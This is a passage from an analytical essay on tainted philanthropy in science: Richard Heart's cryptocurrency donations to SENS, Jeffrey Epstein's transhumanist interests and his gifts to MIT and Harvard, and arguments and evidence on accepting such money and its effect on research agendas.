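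Richard Heart (legal name Richard Schueler) had created a cryptocurrency called Hex and was about to launch a new one on its own network, PulseChain. He asked his followers to "sacrifice" existing cryptocurrency to qualify for an airdrop, a distribution of new coins to selected people. A donation to SENS counted as a sacrifice.

The charity emailed each donor a record of the date, the dollar value and the donor's digital wallet address, and allowed 24 hours for corrections. It then sent the details to Heart so that he could enter the donor in the airdrop, according to Fight Aging!'s *SENS Research Foundation Raises at Least $20 Million* (2021). The $20 million came in during the first two days. One reader commented that the money might let him live to see ageing reversed.

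*Richard Heart's PulseChain gives largest donation in cryptocurrency history* (2021), a PulseChain press release on EIN Presswire, put the final amount at $27 million from more than 2,500 followers, an average of nearly $11,000 each. SENS Research Foundation (2022) recorded only $22,370,396 in cryptocurrency for 2021, 74% of its total income of $30,088,725. The figures may differ because prices changed before the charity sold the coins, or because it recorded some of the followers' money under individual donations, which came to $5.7 million. The lower figure is safer, though it may include cryptocurrency from people unconnected to Heart.

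The same 2022 report reprinted Heart's argument for rejuvenation research. He wrote that cancer and heart disease kill 80% of people, but that curing either would add only three years to life because something else would soon kill the patient. The true share of American deaths is about 40%. Demographers have calculated a gain close to three years for cancer, and such a small gain is a good argument for working on ageing itself.

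The money was a gift from SENS's point of view, since SENS gave its donors nothing of value in return. But the donors expected new coins from Heart that they might be able to sell.

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Heart, Hex, PulseChain and a related exchange, PulseX, in federal court in Brooklyn. It alleged that they had raised more than $1 billion by selling unregistered securities, and that Heart had said "sacrifice" instead of "invest" to get round the law. It also alleged that Heart and PulseChain had spent at least $12 million of investors' money on luxuries, including a 555-carat black diamond. The SEC did not accuse the charity of anything.

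Judge Carol Bagley Amon dismissed the case on 28 February 2025. She held that the SEC had not shown that Heart aimed his conduct at the United States, so her court had no authority over him. She did not decide whether he had broken securities law. The SEC could have filed an amended complaint, but told the court in April that it would not. Heart welcomed the dismissal as a relief for the whole cryptocurrency business.

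Finland, where Heart had lived, opened a separate criminal investigation. In September 2024 a Helsinki court ordered his detention in his absence, on suspicion of aggravated tax fraud and aggravated assault.

All of this came after the donations, so SENS could not have found a lawsuit or a detention order in 2021. It could, however, have asked why a charity was helping to decide who received a new cryptocurrency.

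On 10 August 2021 two women who ran longevity businesses publicly accused de Grey of sexual harassment. The charity had already hired an outside investigator and put him on leave. Later that month it dismissed him, saying he had interfered with the investigation. De Grey apologised for an email to one of the women and disputed the other's more serious accusation. PulseChain issued its press release on 26 August, within days of the dismissal.

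Many of the donors had presumably given because of de Grey, the best-known advocate of repairing the damage of ageing, but the money stayed with the charity. The cryptocurrency alone would have covered SENS's earlier budget of $4 million a year for more than five years. In 2021 SENS spent about $2.9 million on outreach, education and administration, besides its research spending. De Grey started a new charity, the LEV Foundation, in 2022 and had to raise new money for it. SENS merged with Lifespan.io, another longevity charity, in 2024.

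### Epstein's plans and Epstein's payments

Epstein wanted more from transhumanism than most of these donors did, but he spent much less on it. The New York Times published its investigation, *Jeffrey Epstein Hoped to Seed Human Race With His DNA* (Stewart, Goldstein and Silver-Greenberg, 2019), in the month of his arrest. The Epstein files have since added emails, a contract and an invoice. Together, these sources make it possible to distinguish what he talked about from what he bought.

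| Interest | Date | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fathering many children at his New Mexico ranch | Discussed from 2001 | None known |
| Freezing his head and penis | Date unclear | None known |
| Giving to the World Transhumanist Association | 2011 | $20,000 |
| Storing his sperm | By October 2012 | Storage fees |
| Testing his own cells and DNA | 2013–2014 | About $2,000 |
| Making stem cells from his skin and editing their genes | 2013–2014 | Nearly $200,000 proposed |
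| Analysing data for longevity research | 2015 | $30,000 |
| A company to make "designer babies" | 2018 | None known |

The 2011 gift does not match Goertzel's list, which includes only $10,000 from Epstein through the association that year. The other $10,000 may be part of the early matching money for Hong Kong that seems to be missing from the list.

*Epstein Envisioned Seeding Human Race With His DNA*, a newspaper article reprinted in full by Pulse, describes three people who heard about the ranch directly from Epstein, two of them prize-winning scientists, but does not name them. One heard about it at a dinner in 2001 and another at a conference in 2006. The best-known detail, that he wanted 20 women pregnant at a time, has weaker support. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier heard it from a woman who said she worked at NASA, and he could not remember her name. She told him that Epstein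 had taken the idea from the Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank meant to stock sperm from Nobel laureates, which closed in 1999.

In 2019 the newspaper found no evidence that Epstein had carried out the plan. Two accounts now suggest that he tried. Virginia Giuffre wrote in her posthumous memoir that when she was 18 Epstein asked her to bear his child and give up her legal rights to it. Coda Story also quotes a diary that another victim wrote when she was 16 and 17 and shared with federal prosecutors. In it she says that Epstein chose her for her hair and eye colour, and that she gave birth with Ghislaine Maxwell beside her. Coda quotes no other record confirming the birth, and the diarist's lawyers declined to comment. Epstein wrote in January 2019 that he had "no current children", but he lied so often that this denial is unreliable.

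Epstein certainly stored sperm. He was a customer of California Cryobank by October 2012 and signed a new contract on 9 May 2016, according to *Jeffrey Epstein's sperm may have survived him* (2026), a New York Times report republished by News Times. The contract gave control of the sperm to his estate or another legal representative if he died. The company that now owns the bank says it currently holds no samples associated with him. The contract is consistent with the ranch plan but doesn't prove it, since many men store sperm.

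He is not known to have given money to any cryonics organisation, and the claim that he wanted to be frozen comes only from one unnamed transhumanist who spoke to the New York Times.

Epstein came closest to commissioning research when he gave a sample of his own skin. His itinerary for a visit to Harvard on 28 June 2013 listed a skin sample, with George Church's name in brackets. Church, a Harvard geneticist, ran the Personal Genome Project, which collects volunteers' DNA and health data for research. *From skin biopsy to iPS cell proposals*, by the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler in The Niche, reports that by September a laboratory had grown cells from the sample and stored them in liquid nitrogen. Joseph Thakuria, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital who worked with the project, was trying to get Epstein's sample queued for sequencing. STAT's *Jeffrey Epstein’s tissue sample ignited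 a furor in George Church's lab* (2026) reports a row among Church's staff over the request.

In June 2014 Thakuria listed possible work for Epstein that totalled nearly $200,000. It included turning Epstein's skin cells into stem cells, which can grow into other kinds of tissue, and perhaps editing their genes. Another idea, the "Venus project", was a study of the genetics of facial features that might cost $160,000. Knoepfler thinks most of this never happened. Thakuria told CNN that Epstein was a research subject, and that early talks about Epstein funding research "never materialized". The hospital has no record of approving him for the studies in the emails. The only known payment is a 2014 cheque for about $2,000 for genetic tests. IBTimes UK's *'Venus Project:' Jeffrey Epstein Paid for Genetic Testing to Extend His Life* gives the amount in pounds, almost certainly by mistake.

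Nobody has accused Thakuria of wrongdoing, and Knoepfler does not suggest that Thakuria or Church acted improperly. A friend of Church's who had volunteered for the project replied to Knoepfler that such research routinely banks tissue, which explains the sample but not why a volunteer would receive an invoice.

Church's laboratory received money from Epstein and people around him, reportedly about $2 million. Harvard's inquiry found no gift from Epstein himself after his conviction, so any later money must have come from others. Church has apologised for his "nerd tunnel vision" about Epstein. In 2026 he told STAT that he had kept accepting the money "more from a place of greed than need", as quoted in The Niche's *More on Church & Epstein, how simple “no” could have been* (2026). Coda Story reports that Epstein funded a Harvard project aimed at "the end of aging", but gives no date or amount.

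In July and August 2018, a year before his death, Epstein discussed a more radical plan with Bryan Bishop, a Bitcoin programmer. Bishop wanted to start a company that would alter the genes of human embryos. He promised the first "designer baby", and possibly a human clone, within five years. Epstein replied that he had "no issue with investing" as long as nobody saw him leading the project. He also worried that American law would apply to US citizens anywhere. According to jeffreyepsteinfocus's *Epstein Was in Talks About Funding Designer Babies and Human Cloning Company*, his calendar shows a meeting with Bishop on the subject.

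The same writer found no evidence in the files that Epstein paid for any of it, and Bishop has said he never took Epstein's money, according to Epstein Exposed. Bishop also rejects the comparison with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race through controlled breeding. He argues that governments practised eugenics by force, whereas he wants to let parents choose genes.

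## What the donor gets, and the case for taking the money anyway

Epstein was willing to invest in Bryan Bishop's embryo company as long as nobody saw him leading it, but he wanted his ties to universities to be seen. His gifts to scientists brought him no therapy, shares or patents, and after 2008 much of their value to him came from the names he could mention afterwards.

### Recognition and reputation laundering

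Universities routinely thank donors in public by putting their names on buildings, printing lists of supporters and sending letters signed by the president. People learn from this who gave and how much. Reputation laundering means using gifts and the company of respected people to make a damaged name look respectable. The plaque or letter may be the same, but it now leads people to believe that the university looked into the donor and found nothing much wrong, which the gift does not show.

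A donor can receive ordinary recognition for a gift and later use the same gift to launder their reputation. Epstein received normal credit at Harvard for his $6.5 million gift in 2003. In June 2013, his foundation issued a press release about his old gifts to Harvard that left out his conviction.

A donor's motive is a poor test of whether to take the money, because donors usually have several. Braceras and colleagues wrote only that after 2008 Epstein "may have had a second motive" for giving. Goertzel thinks Epstein courted scientists partly because he found them interesting and partly because they made him seem legitimate. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies philanthropy, says in Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026) that rich people still regularly use gifts to cultivate their reputations. He cites the Sackler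 family, whose company marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin, and thinks Epstein stands out only because nobody will defend a paedophile.

### How one acceptance led to the next

Goertzel calls the effect "status by association". Epstein's friendships with Bill Clinton and Prince Andrew, and his gifts to Harvard and MIT, made him seem "odd but legit". Goertzel was 34 when they met, and taking the money felt like joining an exclusive club of top scientists and world leaders.

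Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, made many inquiries, unlike Goertzel, who made none, but they misled him in much the same way. Linda Stone, a former adviser to the Media Lab, introduced him to Epstein in February 2013 in a hallway at a TED conference in Long Beach, California. Several witnesses told Braceras and colleagues that the organisers had barred Epstein from TED, so he met people in hallways or a hotel lobby.

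Over the next four months Ito collected opinions. A staff member sent him Epstein's Wikipedia entry and warned that he "might not be an individual the Lab should work with". According to the entry, at least 40 girls had come forward by 2011, but Epstein had passed a lie-detector test. Ito then asked Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's co-founder, who replied that Marvin Minsky was Epstein's closest friend and had visited him in jail. "I would take Berlusconi's money, so why not Jeff," he added. Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, was then accused of hiring underage prostitutes.

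Stone told Ito that Epstein was "awesome" and advised him to answer doubters with a list of the scientists Epstein had funded. Ito also talked to technology billionaires, and he dined at Epstein's house with Woody Allen and a senior Hyatt executive. Ito told the investigators that Epstein's prominent friends had all vouched for Epstein's character.

Ito put in a lot of time, including about 30 hours talking with Epstein. But Braceras and colleagues mention no conversation between Ito and a police officer, a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer. Stone's confidence came partly from Epstein, who had told her that his light sentence and the lie-detector test proved his innocence. Minsky had received $100,000 for his research from Epstein, and Harvard more than $9 million, so their apparent approval was weak evidence of Epstein's character. Harvard's approval was also out of date, since it had stopped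 taking his money five years earlier.

In December 2014 Ito asked Epstein which institutions "more stuffy than MIT" his foundation was funding. Epstein named Harvard among them, although Harvard had banned his gifts.

Acceptances were easy to find because Epstein advertised them, but refusals left little trace. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at MIT in 2010 when an intermediary offered him Epstein's money for a project on cryptography and nature. He forwarded the message to his mother, who warned him against "getting sucked into this slime machine", and he turned it down. Aaronson forgot the matter until he found his name in the Epstein files in 2026. Vox's *How charities should handle the next Jeffrey Epstein* (2026) reports that a physicist refused Epstein a few months before the 2019 arrest because Epstein was a convicted sex offender. Neither refusal could have warned Ito in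 2013, since the first was private and the second came years later.

### Dinners, a web page and press releases

Epstein made many of his scientific acquaintances through the Edge Foundation, a charity run by the New York literary agent John Brockman. Edge published scientists' essays online and held an annual "billionaires' dinner", where prominent researchers met technology founders. BuzzFeed News calculated in 2019 that Epstein's foundations had given Edge $638,000, about three-quarters of the donations it had received since 2001. Scientists who met Epstein at the dinners had little reason to suspect that he was Edge's main donor.

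Seth Lloyd's book agent introduced him to Epstein at the 2004 dinner. Epstein had no need to repair his reputation then, because the police had not yet investigated him. Edge became more useful to him later, because he had met friends through it who stayed loyal after 2008, including Lloyd.

The page that Martin Nowak's programme put up at Epstein's request also helped Epstein, because a stranger would assume that a page on a Harvard site reflected Harvard's view.

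Epstein controlled his own publicity and made AI a large part of it. *Jeffrey Epstein AI Projects*, an undated website draft in the Epstein files, credits "Jeffrey Epstein AI" with "a key role" in research at MIT's AI laboratories. By August 2014 one of his sites had a page with the same title and the same heading about Minsky and MIT. His recorded gifts for AI research at MIT then totaled $300,000, a third of it given twelve years earlier.

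Epstein's publicists had already sent out several press releases mentioning Goertzel in the autumn of 2013, so people congratulated him on a windfall he had not received. In the summer of 2014 Epstein's foundation announced a gift to MIT for art restoration that it had never made. On 16 September it issued a release headed "MIT Financier, Jeffrey Epstein, Helps Launch Revolutionary Computer Coding for Toddlers", about ScratchJr, a programming language for young children to which Epstein had given nothing. Ito warned two senior colleagues about the "fake release" that day, and MIT complained to Epstein. Two days later MIT recorded his next $100,000 for Joscha Bach.

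Epstein's site also named the MIT physicist Frank Wilczek as a recipient of his funding in 2015. Wilczek denied it, and the investigators found no sign of such a gift to MIT.

### The argument for accepting

Most people who defend taking money from a disgraced donor rely on some version of this argument:

1. The money will do good in the hands of researchers.
2. The donor's wealth did not come from his crime.
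3. If the gift is small and secret, the donor gains nothing from it.
4. The university should therefore accept the gift.

Derek Bok defended the first premise in a 1979 open letter, when he was Harvard's president. He argued that accepting a gift does not endorse the giver, and that tangible benefits should outweigh "more abstract, symbolic considerations". He was interim president when Harvard kept Epstein's money in 2006, and he stood by the letter, according to WGBH's *Harvard, MIT and Epstein’s Dirty Money* (2019). Columbia Journalism Review calls Negroponte's version the "transmutation" argument, in which a university turns bad people's money into creative research. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by The Ethics Centre, summed up the reasoning by asking whether one would rather Epstein or a scientist had $5 million.

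The answer is obvious only if money is all that changes hands. Epstein expected something in return for his gifts, and he still had the rest of his fortune. How much good a gift does also depends on who receives it. Epstein's $45,000 released $405,000 in Hong Kong grants for Goertzel's project. His $750,000 to MIT after his conviction was about an eighth of one per cent of the donations MIT received in the 2019 financial year alone.

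The second premise depends on a distinction that Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig drew in his 2019 essay *On Joi and MIT*. He sorted donors into four types: people whose money raises no moral question, people who made their money in controversial businesses, convicted criminals whose money did not come from the crime, and people whose money came from conduct that everyone should condemn. He put Epstein in the third group.

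MIT never established that Epstein was a suitable donor. In December 2014 Israel Ruiz, MIT's treasurer, asked for a check on the source of a proposed gift, but only through the tax number of Epstein's foundation, which could identify the charity but not how Epstein had become rich. In 2019 the retail billionaire Leslie Wexner, once Epstein's main client, accused him of misappropriating vast sums. Goertzel now suspects that Epstein's money came from blackmail and theft, though that is a guess.

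Even if Epstein had earned his wealth honestly, it would not have been separate from his crimes, because he paid the girls he abused. The Wikipedia entry that MIT's vice-presidents received in June 2013 described a mother's complaint that her 14-year-old daughter had been paid $300 at his mansion.

### How MIT agreed to keep the money

The third premise has been tested most fully, because MIT adopted it as a policy. Epstein had already tested MIT with his two 2012 gifts for Lloyd's work. Learning that MIT would accept them was useful to him even if nobody outside MIT heard about it. Lloyd told the investigators he believed he had checked beforehand and that MIT had no rule against gifts from felons. By March 2013, when Ito had his staff look Epstein up, MIT's records listed him as a $100,000 donor.

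In May 2013 Epstein sent the unrequested $100,000 for Ito's discretionary fund. Ito described it to an assistant as money to "get started" and was already thinking about what Epstein might support "more substantially". The decision then went back and forth for two weeks:

- **13 June.** The official who recorded gifts alerted Jeffrey Newton, MIT's head of fundraising, and attached two links. One led to an admiring magazine profile from 2002 and the other to the press release about Harvard, which Epstein's foundation had put out the day before. Gregory Morgan, MIT's general counsel, skimmed both and asked what the controversy was. The official then sent the Wikipedia entry.
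- **The following week.** Newton and two of his staff concluded that MIT should refuse. On 21 June a Media Lab employee told Ito that the return of the gift was "pretty close to a done deal". Ito wrote to Newton that a much larger gift might follow.
- **24 June.** Newton told Ito that MIT would not take the money. By Newton's account, Ito suggested ways round this, such as having Epstein swap donations with someone else's foundation.
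- **By 26 June.** Newton, Morgan and Ruiz agreed to keep the gift and accept others, provided that they were anonymous and unpublicised, relatively small, and unrestricted in purpose. "I think this is the best we can do right now," Newton wrote.

MIT changed its records to list Epstein's gifts since 2012 as anonymous. Nobody the investigators interviewed could remember another case in which MIT rather than the donor had insisted on anonymity.

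Braceras and colleagues judged that the three men acted in good faith, broke no MIT rule and gained nothing personally. The terms were a serious attempt to use the money without letting Epstein whitewash his name. But Epstein's publicity had nearly misled the men at the outset, because Morgan relied on the first two links and saw nothing wrong with him.

### How the conditions failed

The ban on restricted gifts failed first. Epstein's next donation, in November 2013, was $150,000 to support Bach.

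The word "small" had no fixed meaning, and by December 2014 it covered gifts of several million dollars.

| Date | Limit on Epstein's gifts |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | "Relatively small" |
| December 2013 | No set figure, but large sums would draw attention |
| December 2014 | Under $10 million |
| February 2017 | Under $5 million a year, preferably $1–2 million |

Ito told Epstein in 2014 that gifts under $10 million "should be no problem", though a gift one-hundredth that size had worried the vice-presidents eighteen months earlier. In 2016 he suggested that Epstein pay for a $12 million fellowship programme, and in 2018 he sought $1.5 million for another researcher. Epstein never gave MIT more than $150,000 at a time, but the prospect of millions gave Ito a reason to keep seeing him.

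Small gifts also attract less scrutiny. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, told Michigan Public that big universities often vet only their biggest donors. MIT had meant its limit on gift size to protect the university, but small gifts had also been Epstein's best way of getting past university officials.

Secrecy failed as soon as Epstein began to boast about MIT. In January 2015, when a Reuters reporter asked about the false press releases, the Media Lab denied them without mentioning Epstein's actual gifts. The investigators found no evidence that his boasting led anyone to reconsider the arrangement. In 2017, Morgan advised colleagues to assume that "eventually everything becomes public".

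The secrecy also kept information from MIT's own leaders. In late 2016 Robert Millard, who chaired its governing board, asked for the files on Epstein because Ito wanted his help raising money from Epstein. The employee who looked found Epstein marked "anonymous" with no giving history, and did not learn until 2019 that he had donated. Millard had reminded Ito that anonymous was not the same as secret. He told the investigators that a donor may reasonably ask for anonymity, but an institution should not insist on secrecy.

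None of the conditions mentioned visits. Epstein came to MIT on 28 June 2013, two days after Newton's decision, and toured the Media Lab with Ito. He had visited at least nine times by April 2017. The investigators found no evidence that MIT's senior administrators knew about the visits. He met professors and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and he twice met an executive of the John Templeton Foundation, a large funder of research. In October 2015 he met two students who led the Media Lab's digital currency project.

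By 2016 Ito was trying to hide Epstein. After Minsky's death that January, Epstein asked whether he could come to the memorial. Ito kept him in his own office during the event, and a staff member told colleagues they could post photographs as long as Epstein wasn't in them. Epstein's visits stopped after staff complained in late 2017.

A donor gains a good deal from private meetings with MIT's professors and from being able to mention them to others. Secrecy only kept Epstein's name off a list of supporters, and he publicized his support himself.

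### Lessig on anonymity

The New Yorker published an account of the gifts on 6 September 2019, and Ito resigned the next day. In *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, he had promised to raise an equal sum for charities that support trafficking survivors. His friend Lessig published *On Joi and MIT* on 8 September.

Lessig wrote that he would prefer universities to take only clean money. But since they also take money from criminals, he argued, they should at least keep it anonymous, so that the donor cannot use it to improve his reputation. Critics saw the secrecy at MIT as a moral failing, but Lessig wrote, "I see it as exactly the opposite" (quoted in Köver and Fanta's *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig*).

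He made an exception for Epstein, whose gift he called "a ticking time bomb". He argued that people at the Media Lab would one day discover who had supported them and be hurt by it, especially those who had suffered abuse. In an addendum he suggested that a university might take a tax fraudster's money anonymously, but not Epstein's.

Lessig had his own reasons to regret the gifts. In *A flash of anger*, the draft of a podcast episode, he describes how Ito consulted him before soliciting Epstein. Ito thought Epstein had been "scared straight" by his conviction. Lessig, whose choir director had abused him for years as a boy, felt sick but put the feeling aside and answered as a lawyer, with something like "if you are sure". He now thinks he should have told Ito what it is like for a survivor to learn that an abuser funds the place where she works, knowledge he calls "a poison".

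The New York Times published an interview with Lessig under a headline suggesting that he was doubling down, and that anyone taking Epstein's money should do so secretly. Lessig sued for defamation in January 2020. His *Complaint and Demand for Trial by Jury* (2020) quotes an editor's reply that Lessig plainly had defended Ito's fundraising. The headline was unfair, because Lessig had written that taking the money was wrong even in secret. The newspaper changed the headline that April, and Lessig dropped the suit.

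The philosopher Kate Manne objected that the only victims in Lessig's essay were Ito, the young Lessig and the Media Lab's staff, with no mention of the girls Epstein had abused. Lessig did take survivors' pain seriously, but mainly as a consequence of disclosure. On that view a perfectly kept secret would have done no harm, which overlooks the girls themselves. Even when the donor is a tax fraudster, Lessig's rule has the weakness Millard ran into, because a university that hides a donor's name also hides it from its own staff.

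Reich proposes nearly the reverse of Lessig's rule. He wants private universities to disclose every donor, the amount and any restrictions, so that outsiders can judge the gifts. He allows that a criminal who has served his sentence might give money as atonement, if the university debates the gift in public. Several witnesses said that Ito believed in redemption, and Lloyd thought he was helping Epstein's rehabilitation. But Epstein was not atoning for his offence, because he denied it. He told Goertzel that enemies had framed him and told Stone that he had been wrongly convicted.

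### Complicity and corrupted judgement

Some philosophers think accepting a tainted gift can be wrong even if it stays secret and the money is well spent. In *Frederick Douglass and the Political Theory of Dirty Money*, Saunders-Hastings (2021) finds this argument in an 1846 campaign. The Free Church of Scotland had raised about £3,000 in the United States, largely from Presbyterians in the slaveholding South. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, toured Britain telling audiences that the church should send the money back.

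One of Douglass's two main complaints was about what philosophers call expressive harm, the damage an act does through the message it sends. By treating slaveholders as benefactors, the church raised their standing and implied that their crimes were not serious enough to end a friendship. This made it complicit in slavery even though it officially opposed it.

Douglass also complained that the money corrupted the church's judgement. Its leaders had to justify keeping the gift, so they began making excuses for the givers. He thought they had sinned more in defending the money than in taking it.

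Anonymity may reduce expressive harm, but it doesn't stop recipients from making excuses. When a colleague raised the new allegations against Epstein in January 2015, Ito replied that they might "help clear him", though he thought it unlikely. He also discussed with Epstein how to "mollify the bad press". Goertzel dismissed the same allegations while asking Epstein for another $25,000. Both men may have believed what they wrote. Douglass would have expected this, since he thought the churchmen had talked themselves into their position.

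Critics often accuse such campaigns of hypocrisy. Columbia Journalism Review reports that some people at MIT resented the attention to Epstein because MIT had also accepted money from the Saudi crown prince. One Media Lab graduate was more appalled by the lab's ties to David Koch, whose family funded groups that deny climate change. Saunders-Hastings replies that Douglass used one scandalous gift to make people look at slavery, and never claimed to sort all money into clean and dirty. This is a good defence of campaigners, but a university official deciding whether to accept a gift still needs some way to distinguish a donor like Epstein from one like Koch.

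Some also call refusing money self-indulgent, because the donor's critics keep their hands clean while research goes unfunded. A Star Tribune column argues in reply that refusal can have good consequences, since it penalises wrongdoing and denies wrongdoers the legitimacy they want. Epstein's behaviour supports this, as the refusals disappointed him enough that he spent $100,000 to find out whether MIT would be different. The penalty works only while most institutions refuse, and MIT undercut the others by secretly accepting his money.

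The public seems to side with those who would refuse. *When tainted money should fund public goods* (Rahwan and Leuker, 2023) describes experiments with two samples of Americans (2,019 and 2,566 people) and with 694 professional fundraisers. Each person read about an invented donor and decided whether the institution should take the money. Both the public and the fundraisers generally rejected donations from criminals and accepted those from merely controversial donors. Anonymity made little difference, and fundraisers were warier of large gifts than the public was. The experiments began in December 2019, so the Epstein scandal may have influenced the answers. A survey cannot settle whether taking the money is right, but the result on anonymity bears on MIT's hope that anonymity would protect its reputation.

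### Harm on campus, and the strongest case for refusing

The people most affected by Epstein's visits had no say in them. Many at the Media Lab recalled that colleagues called him "Voldemort", after the Harry Potter villain whose name people avoid. Ito's assistant was so uneasy that the head of fundraising took her place when Epstein arrived. A student helping to prepare a thank-you present felt uncomfortable when she learnt it was for him. Braceras and colleagues concluded that MIT's leaders had weighed the risk to the university's reputation but not the damage to people on campus, particularly survivors of sexual assault.

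That is the strongest reason to refuse, because it holds whether or not the wealth was clean and even if the gift stays secret. The donor's visits and the strain on staff begin long before any newspaper finds out. The institution gets the money, but much of the burden falls on people who never agreed to the bargain. In Epstein's case the sums were also too small to matter much to MIT.

Junior staff objected in February 2019, when Epstein tried to send the Media Lab $25,000. One of them told Ito that the lab had just given its 2018 Disobedience Award to founders of the #MeToo movement and would look hypocritical if it took the money. Ito agreed to return it and apologised to Epstein. "If you wind back the clock," Negroponte told a staff meeting that September, "I would still say, 'Take it.'" The Daily Beast's *MIT Media Lab Founder*|The Daily Beast reported this as meaning that he would say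 so even knowing the later allegations, but he could also have meant that he would give the same advice based on what he knew in 2013.

Refusing the money is harder for someone with no institution behind him. Aaronson already had a post at MIT when his mother advised him against Epstein, and she reminded him that he did not care much about money. Goertzel told Epstein in 2013 that his only other ready source of money was his pension fund.

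## Did the money change the research?

Goertzel had only a pension fund to fall back on, so he was easier to influence than a professor with a salary. But a researcher can take a patron's money and carry on exactly as before, so a list of payments cannot show that a patron affected the work. The money had an agenda effect if it changed which questions people studied, who studied them, or how. Finding such an effect means estimating what would have happened without the money.

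Patrons can make such a difference in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| Agenda effect | What the money does | Test: without the money… |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people at work | Pays a person or group to continue research they already wanted to do | …would they have stopped, or found another funder? |
| Choosing who gets a platform | Gives chosen people a post, a stage or an introduction | …would they have reached the same audience? |
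| Bending proposals | Leads researchers to offer projects that suit the patron's interests | …would they have offered the same projects to somebody else? |
| Steering results | Changes what researchers find or publish | …would an independent team have reached the same conclusions? |

The answers are estimates. The best evidence is usually what a researcher did before the gifts began and after they stopped.

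### How much it costs to redirect a scientist

Private donors pay for a substantial minority of American research. Michigan Public cites estimates that philanthropy provides at least 20% of science funding at US institutions. The economist Fiona Murray estimated in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (2013) that it provides almost 30% of research funds at leading universities. In the National Science Foundation's annual survey of university research spending, nonprofit funders account for only about 6%. Much of the gap arises because the survey counts endowment income from past gifts as the university's own money, while Murray counts it as philanthropy.

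National shares are a poor guide to any particular field. Braceras and colleagues report that MIT received $1.8 billion in research funding in its 2019 financial year, so Epstein's gifts made little difference to its finances. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, depended almost entirely on patrons for money.

Even a large donor may find it hard to change what scientists study. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, measured how hard in *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), using records from the National Institutes of Health. Scientists can propose almost anything they like to the agency, or they can answer a request for applications, which sets money aside for a particular topic. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), set out his method:

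1. He scored how similar each request was to each scientist's earlier work.
2. He estimated how many other scientists would apply. A bigger pot attracts more rivals, and an analysis that ignores them makes scientists look less interested in money than they are.
3. He then estimated how similarity, money and expected competition each affected a scientist's own decision to apply.
4. By comparing the effects of similarity and money, he worked out how much extra funding would make up for an unfamiliar topic.

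Myers estimated the elasticity at about 0.1, so a 10% rise in expected funding changed a scientist's topic by roughly 1%. According to an abstract of his earlier working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a difference of that size qualitatively small. Familiarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

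The scientists who did win targeted grants, though, changed direction significantly and did not change back. Redirecting a scientist is expensive, but the funder does not have to keep paying.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of American professors, supports the same conclusion. When the professors chose between hypothetical grants, making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer changed the probability of their choosing a given research strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on untenured professors. Myers's evidence is stronger because it comes from real grant applications.

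Epstein probably spent far too little to redirect many scientists. His gifts to MIT after 2008, spread over five years, total less than the extra annual funding Myers estimated it would take to redirect one. But this comparison probably understates how much he could influence Goertzel's research. Myers studied biomedical researchers who could apply for other grants, whereas a man struggling to pay his rent may change topics for much less.

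A patron can also choose people who already work on what interests him, so he doesn't need to get them to change topics. Goertzel, Minsky and Bach were all trying to understand general intelligence before Epstein paid them anything. If his money affected AI, it more likely affected whose work continued than what they worked on.

### Whose work would have stopped

Patrons made the biggest difference to the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had no degree, and in 2000 hardly any employer would have paid him to think about superhuman machines. Without the Atkinses he might have gone on writing in his spare time, but there would have been no staff and no Summits. Others, including Nick Bostrom, reached the same problem by a different route. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and he too relied on a private patron, the computing author James Martin. Without the Singularity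 Institute, work on the dangers of AI would probably have begun somewhat later and in a more academic form.

Goertzel's case is weaker evidence that the money changed the research than his account of 2001 suggests. The New Mexico fellowship rescued him at a bad moment, but he had pursued AGI since the 1980s and kept at it between jobs and failed companies. He started OpenCog before Epstein funded it and was still working on its successor, Hyperon, years after Epstein died. Without Epstein, he would probably have worked more slowly, with a smaller team in Hong Kong, and might not have finished a book.

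The Hong Kong government probably had more influence than Epstein over that team's choice of subject. It paid nine-tenths of the cost and wanted practical applications, so the programmers worked on robots and conversation software.

Epstein's money mattered least to the tenured professors. Neither Lloyd's work nor Minsky's depended on it. Lloyd told the MIT investigators that after the 2012 gifts Epstein asked him every year whether he needed more, and that he said no. Lloyd did ask Epstein for help with a sabbatical in 2016. Minsky was 74 and already famous when Epstein gave MIT $100,000 for his research.

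### Who got a platform

Epstein tended to pay for platforms for people who were already prominent. In March 2006, four months before his first criminal charge, he funded a gathering of about 20 leading physicists in the US Virgin Islands called "Confronting Gravity". Three had won Nobel Prizes and three more later did, according to Michigan Public (2026). The meeting lasted nearly a week and included a submarine ride for Stephen Hawking, and its publicity mentioned a trip to the private island of "the science philanthropist Jeffrey Epstein". The physicists didn't need Epstein's help to be heard, and he gained more standing from the meeting than they did.

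In November 2010 Charles Harper, who had approached Scott Aaronson on Epstein's behalf, wrote to Epstein about a conference on "Cryptography in Nature". He suggested a theme: people should hurry to think with Aaronson before he turned 30. Aaronson writes in *The time I didn't meet Jeffrey Epstein* that he sees no sign the conference ever happened, and that he wasn't invited to one.

Bach's post passes the test more clearly. MIT hired him largely because Epstein subsidised the cost, so without Epstein he would probably not have been at the Media Lab. He would still have been a cognitive scientist with his own research programme, but at a less famous institution, and the Media Lab's reputation helped him to meet people.

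### From the Singularity Summits to DeepMind

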